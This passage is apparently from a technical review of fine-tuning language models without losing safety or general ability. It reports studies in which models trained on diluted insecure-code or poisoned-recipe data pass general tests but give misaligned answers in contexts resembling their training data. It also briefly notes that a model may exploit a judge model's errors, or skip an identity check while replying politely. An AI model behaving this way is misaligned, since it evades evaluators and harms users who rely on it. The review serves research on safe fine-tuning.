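The 24 general questions were nothing like the training data, so a model could pass them and still misbehave in settings that resembled its training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens when developers dilute bad data with good data.

GPT-4o models fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the same questions came with a system prompt requiring answers in the form of a Python string, the misaligned share rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the model trained on 90%. The corresponding shares for GPT-4.1 were 31.2% and 43.3%.

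In another experiment, 20% of the data were bad examples, which were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. Its score on a truthfulness test matched the original model's, so that test did not reveal the problem either.

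Kaczér and colleagues found that interleaving nearly eliminated misaligned answers to general questions, but Dubiński and colleagues got the same result from models that still misbehaved in contexts resembling their training data. This weakens the case for interleaving as a complete defence. The KL penalty also needs to be tested in such contexts.

Training on good data afterwards left less misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and reduced its misalignment on their standard questions to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, 10,000 helpful conversations lowered the rate under the coding prompt to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

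On-policy data, meaning answers the model wrote itself, reduced misalignment in some models but not all. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for them. They then tested it on unrelated questions with the same system prompt. The model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% after training on another model's. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. These experiments used SFT on saved answers, so they are only indirect evidence about RL.

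### Faults in safety scoring

All these rates depend on which questions researchers ask and how a judge scores the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined both. They trained LoRA adapters for four Llama and Qwen models on five data sets, using four settings for each pairing of model and data set. After each of five passes through the data, they tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections.

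Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on a science quiz, its measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Much of that rise probably came from the model losing the ability to write a proper answer.

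Suppose a model responds to 100 harmful requests with 60 clear refusals, 10 harmful answers and 30 stray letters. If the judge marks 20 of the letters as unsafe, the reported rate of harmful answers is 30%, three times the true rate. Counting all the letters as safe would give 10% but hide that the model no longer refuses properly, so incoherent answers need to be reported in a separate column.

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, misalignment and incoherence rose together. Among models below a set level of incoherence, less than 1% of answers were misaligned.

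The choice of test prompts can also reverse a result. After an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on school maths, it was safer than the original on one set of prompts (SORRY-Bench) and less safe on another (BeaverTails-Intent). The choice of judge can have the same effect. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard classified fewer of its responses as harmful after five passes than after one, but a second judge, which checked whether the model had complied with the request, classified more of them as compliant. The two judges measure different things, since a model can discuss a harmful request without giving dangerous help, but the small model's incoherent answers may also have caused misclassifications.

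These findings weaken several earlier claims. The rise from 9.4% to 17.1% in the small Llama model that learned yes-or-no reading questions may be partly a scoring error. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result from Qi and colleagues is less vulnerable to this error because Alpaca trains a model to write full answers. But they tested that model after a single pass, which could exaggerate the lasting damage, because safety in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments was generally worst after one or two passes and then recovered.

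The evidence for Safe LoRA also becomes less consistent. These are the retest results for two Qwen models with the safest version of Safe LoRA.

| Model and task | LoRA: task accuracy | LoRA: harmful responses | Safe LoRA: task accuracy | Safe LoRA: harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, school maths | 72.8% | 8.5% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Qwen 4B, science quiz | 86.9% | 48.7% | 84.8% | 4.5% |
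| Qwen 8B, science reasoning | 77.7% | 5.7% | 67.8% | 6.6% |

Safe LoRA improved both accuracy and safety in the first case and worsened both in the last. The large drop in harmful responses after the science quiz may come partly from restoring the model's ability to write sentences. The comparison also favours Safe LoRA on safety, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked its safest version using the same prompts they report results on, but picked the LoRA version by task accuracy.

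A sound comparison of safety, like one of ability, needs the same prompts and equal gain from fine-tuning for every method. Researchers should also check for over-refusal and report harmful answers, refusals and incoherent answers separately. They should use at least two collections of prompts and two judges, and have people check a sample.

The tests should also resemble the model's job. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of the fine-tuning task. For the support assistant, that means asking for a function call it ought to refuse, such as one that sends a customer's address to a stranger. Where a reward might encourage rule-breaking, researchers can check the record of what the model did, as Shen's program does, because an assistant can skip an identity check and still write a polite and harmless reply.

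## What each method requires and whether they combine

A developer can't always use the remedy that performs best in tests. RL needs some way to score answers, and Safe LoRA needs the model's weights, which many companies can't access. But developers can usually combine remedies, because they act on different parts of training. RL changes where the answers come from, replay and safety-data mixing add to the training data, and adapters and projections limit how the weights can change.

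### Requirements and costs

| Method | What it needs | Cost compared with plain SFT | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | Prompts, a grader, and a model that already succeeds sometimes | Writing and grading many answers per prompt | Reward, learning rate, answers per prompt, drift penalty |
| SDFT | Demonstrations and control of the training loss | About 1.9 to 2.5 times the compute, and up to about four times the training time | Learning rate, teacher speed |
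| LoRA | The weights, or a service that trains adapters | About a third less compute than full fine-tuning | Learning rate, rank, matrices to adapt |
| Replay | Earlier data, or a substitute | (1 + ρ) times the compute | Amount, source, loss |
| Safety-data mixing | Harmful requests with refusals, and similar harmless requests with answers | Often a few per cent more | Number and type of examples |
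| OSFT | The weights | Decomposing each matrix, then projecting during training | Share of directions frozen |
| Safe LoRA | The weights of the chat model and its unaligned base model | A calculation for each adapted layer after training | Threshold |

Each step of full fine-tuning has three parts that take about the same amount of compute: running the model forward, calculating how the error depends on each layer's inputs, and calculating how it depends on each layer's weights. LoRA avoids nearly all of the third part. That leaves about two-thirds of the compute, which fits the figure of about 67% in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing an experiment of the same name.

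A KL penalty adds a forward pass through the original model, which by this count raises compute by a third for full fine-tuning and by half for LoRA. Riemer and colleagues expect the extra pass to add little overhead with LoRA, but it is still needed because the adapter changes the inputs to later layers.

RL with GRPO learns from a prompt only if some attempts score better than others. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, a batch of 16 attempts has only a 15% chance of containing a success. At 0.1%, the chance is under 2%. With success rates this low, a developer needs to run SFT first or use an easier version of the task.

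### What a hosted service allows

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service usually uploads data, chooses a few settings and can then use the tuned model, but can't access its weights. Replay and safety-data mixing are still possible because they only change the training file. The customer can also replay the model's own answers by sending it general prompts before fine-tuning and saving the responses. SDFT, OSFT, Safe LoRA and replay with a KL loss are usually unavailable because they require control of the loss or the weights.

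As of 24 November 2026, Google Cloud let customers tune its Gemini models with SFT, RL or preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Its RL service trains a LoRA adapter, so anyone who uses it combines RL with LoRA. Customers can also run SFT first and continue with RL. They can use up to 16 reward functions at once, including exact matches with a reference answer, a Gemini model acting as judge, and their own Python code.

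Amazon added RL to its Bedrock service in December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average*, 2025). By August 2026 the service covered Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and two open models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B (AWS, *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*). The service uses GRPO, with rewards from the customer's code or a judge model. The guide recommends starting with 100 to 200 examples, using SFT first if rewards stay at zero, and questioning the need for RL if rewards already exceed 95%. The guide advertises accuracy gains but gives no figures for forgetting.

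OpenAI also offered RL with customer-written graders, which could score the contents of tool calls, but it is closing its fine-tuning service. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed o4-mini as the only model available for RL. As of August 2026, its *Deprecations* page gave 23 October 2026 as that model's shutdown date. The service stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start training jobs from 6 January 2027.

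Among these services' documents, the June guide describes the most detailed safety checks. OpenAI screened the training data, tested each tuned model in 13 categories such as violence, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocked models that failed too many tests in any category. Microsoft described similar checks before and after training in March 2025. Google's November overview and Amazon's August guide don't mention any safety test of the tuned model.

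These checks can't replace a company's own tests. A model can lose some of its refusals and still pass a fixed threshold, and checks based on general categories are unlikely to catch a support assistant that gives out addresses without checking who is asking. Screening may also interfere with safety-data mixing, because a safety example has to contain a harmful request and Microsoft's service rejected training files with content above a set level of harm. A customer may need to use milder requests, or ones specific to the company's work.

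Some services give customers much more control. As of May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* let them write their own loss and training loop for open-weight models, sample answers during training and download the trained weights. Customers can therefore use replay and RL in the same run, then apply Safe LoRA afterwards if the base model is public. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, so it can't do full fine-tuning.

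### RL with a rank-one adapter

The best-known evidence that RL works with very small adapters comes from *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind Tinker. It compared LoRA with full fine-tuning when training Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, with a reward for correct answers. With the learning rate tuned for each setting, even rank-1 LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates. Larger experiments with Qwen3-8B and harder maths problems gave similar results.

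The explanation is that RL gives the model very little information to store. If each attempt is simply right or wrong, its reward carries at most one bit. Training on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore supplies at most

$$10{,}000 \times 32 \times 1 = 320{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

while a rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million trainable values. The true amount is usually lower, since a reward carries only about 0.47 bits when the model succeeds 90% of the time. In SFT, every token of an answer can carry information, so a large data set can exceed a small adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium SFT data sets but learned less efficiently on larger ones.

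*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2026) also combined RL with LoRA and cheaply produced competitive reasoning models with only 1.5 billion weights.

These results measure learning, so they don't show that a rank-1 adapter forgets less. A rank-1 change to the weights can be any size. In Huang and colleagues' adapter comparison, GRPO training on maths preserved general ability about as well with full fine-tuning as with rank-8 LoRA. With RL, LoRA's main benefit therefore seems to be that it needs less hardware. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as running the model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it.

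### A small replay buffer for an adapter

With SFT, adding replay to LoRA can make a much bigger difference to forgetting. In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Large on eight kinds of text in turn, including medical abstracts, financial news and novels. For replay, they kept 16 passages from each earlier kind and drew on them at every fourth training step. The buffer held 128 passages in total, about 1 MB.

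The results below are changes in perplexity relative to the original model. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. The first column of results shows the average change on each kind of text just after training on it. The second shows the average change on the seven earlier kinds at the end of the series.

| Method | New text | Earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | −24.3% | +11.7% |
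| LoRA with replay | −22.4% | −13.7% |
| LoRA with EWC, medium penalty | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| LoRA with EWC, strong penalty | −14.7% | −11.7% |
| GAIN | −17.3% | −13.4% |
| GAIN with replay | −16.1% | −15.1% |

Without replay, the LoRA model ended up worse at predicting the earlier texts than it had been before any training. With replay, it kept more than half of what it had gained on them and learned the new texts almost as well. Replay also did better on both measures than elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to important weights, at the two settings shown.

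GAIN, the paper's own method, only scales existing weights up or down. It caused little forgetting without replay, but the model learned less than it did using LoRA with replay. Yao and colleagues attribute the retention to GAIN keeping each layer's output within directions the original matrix could already produce. That can't be the full explanation, because a full-rank square matrix can already produce every direction, so LoRA can't add new ones either.

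GPT-2 Large has 774 million weights and was not trained as an assistant, so it had no refusals or conversational habits to lose. The test also replayed the same kinds of text that it later used to measure the model. The size of the benefit is therefore a poor guide to what replay would do for a modern chat model. It is easier to trust that replay helps, because Riemer and colleagues also found that it greatly reduced LoRA's forgetting in chat models with up to 14 billion weights.

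Yao and colleagues ran LoRA without replay on models with up to 70 billion weights and found heavy forgetting in those models too, but some of it probably came from a learning rate that was too high. At that rate, training Mistral-7B on medical abstracts made it 5.4% worse at predicting such abstracts, whereas training at a lower rate made it 3.7% better.

### RL with safety data or protected weights

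There is less evidence on adding replay or safety data to RL. Kaczér and colleagues found that mixing safe data into GRPO training didn't hold back learning, but they didn't measure whether it protected safety. *RL Forgets!* showed that RL can also be combined with limits on weight changes, using a penalty on selected weights.

One way to protect refusals during RL is to add harmful prompts and reward the model for refusing them. In GRPO, these prompts would have little effect until refusals began to weaken. If the model generates eight responses to each prompt and refuses 99% of the time, all eight will be refusals for about 92% of prompts. Those groups earn equal rewards and cause no update. If the refusal rate drops to 70%, about 94% of prompts produce both refusals and harmful answers, and training pushes the model back towards refusing.

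The reward would also need to cover harmless requests that sound dangerous, or the model could score well by refusing everything. A developer with no grader for refusals could instead add a replay loss to the RL loss, using the model's earlier refusals and ordinary answers as the replayed text.

### A tool-use task with 5,000 examples and no grader

Suppose the support company has 5,000 customer messages, each with a good response, but no program to score new responses. It should first check whether it could use the examples to grade them. If a response is a single function call with fixed arguments, a program can compare the model's call with the one in the example, and Google's service has a JSON match for this.

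Exact matching works badly when several responses would be right. It gives no reward for calling a different function that finds the order equally well, or for asking a sensible question in different words. It also removes some of RL's advantage, because the model can't keep its own way of solving the problem if that differs from the saved answer.

If matching won't work, SFT with replay and safety examples is a reasonable starting point. The company could train on 4,000 examples, use 500 to choose settings and keep 500 for the final test. With an accuracy of 65%, a 500-question test has a standard error of about 2 points, compared with nearly 5 for a test of 97 questions. It could then add:

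- 1,000 general prompts with the original model's own answers
- 150 harmful requests with clear refusals
- 150 harmless requests that resemble them, with helpful answers
- 50 cases in which a caller asks about someone else's order and the assistant checks who is asking

These amounts are guesses based on the earlier experiments, and the company would have to adjust them. It should also check how the training program averages the loss. If a tool call takes 15 tokens and a general answer takes 200, the 4,000 tool calls contain 60,000 tokens and the 1,000 general answers contain 200,000. Averaging the loss over tokens would give replay most of the weight, and the model might learn the tool calls slowly. Weighting each example equally avoids this.

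A LoRA adapter should have enough capacity for such short answers, so the company can choose a modest rank and focus on tuning the learning rate. It could try four learning rates and compare them on both improvement at the new task and retention of earlier abilities, with a separate limit on how much safety can decline.

If the model still forgets too much, a company that has the weights can scale down the adapter without further training, or switch to SDFT, which needs demonstrations but no grader. A customer of Google's service can compare checkpoints from different passes and choose an earlier one, or train again at a lower learning rate.

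RL remains possible if the company can build a reliable judge model. The sample job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* uses 16 answers per prompt and 15 passes, so even 300 prompts would produce 72,000 answers, too many for people to grade. A judge model could score that many, but the company would need to compare its scores with human ones on a sample before and after training, since the assistant may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.
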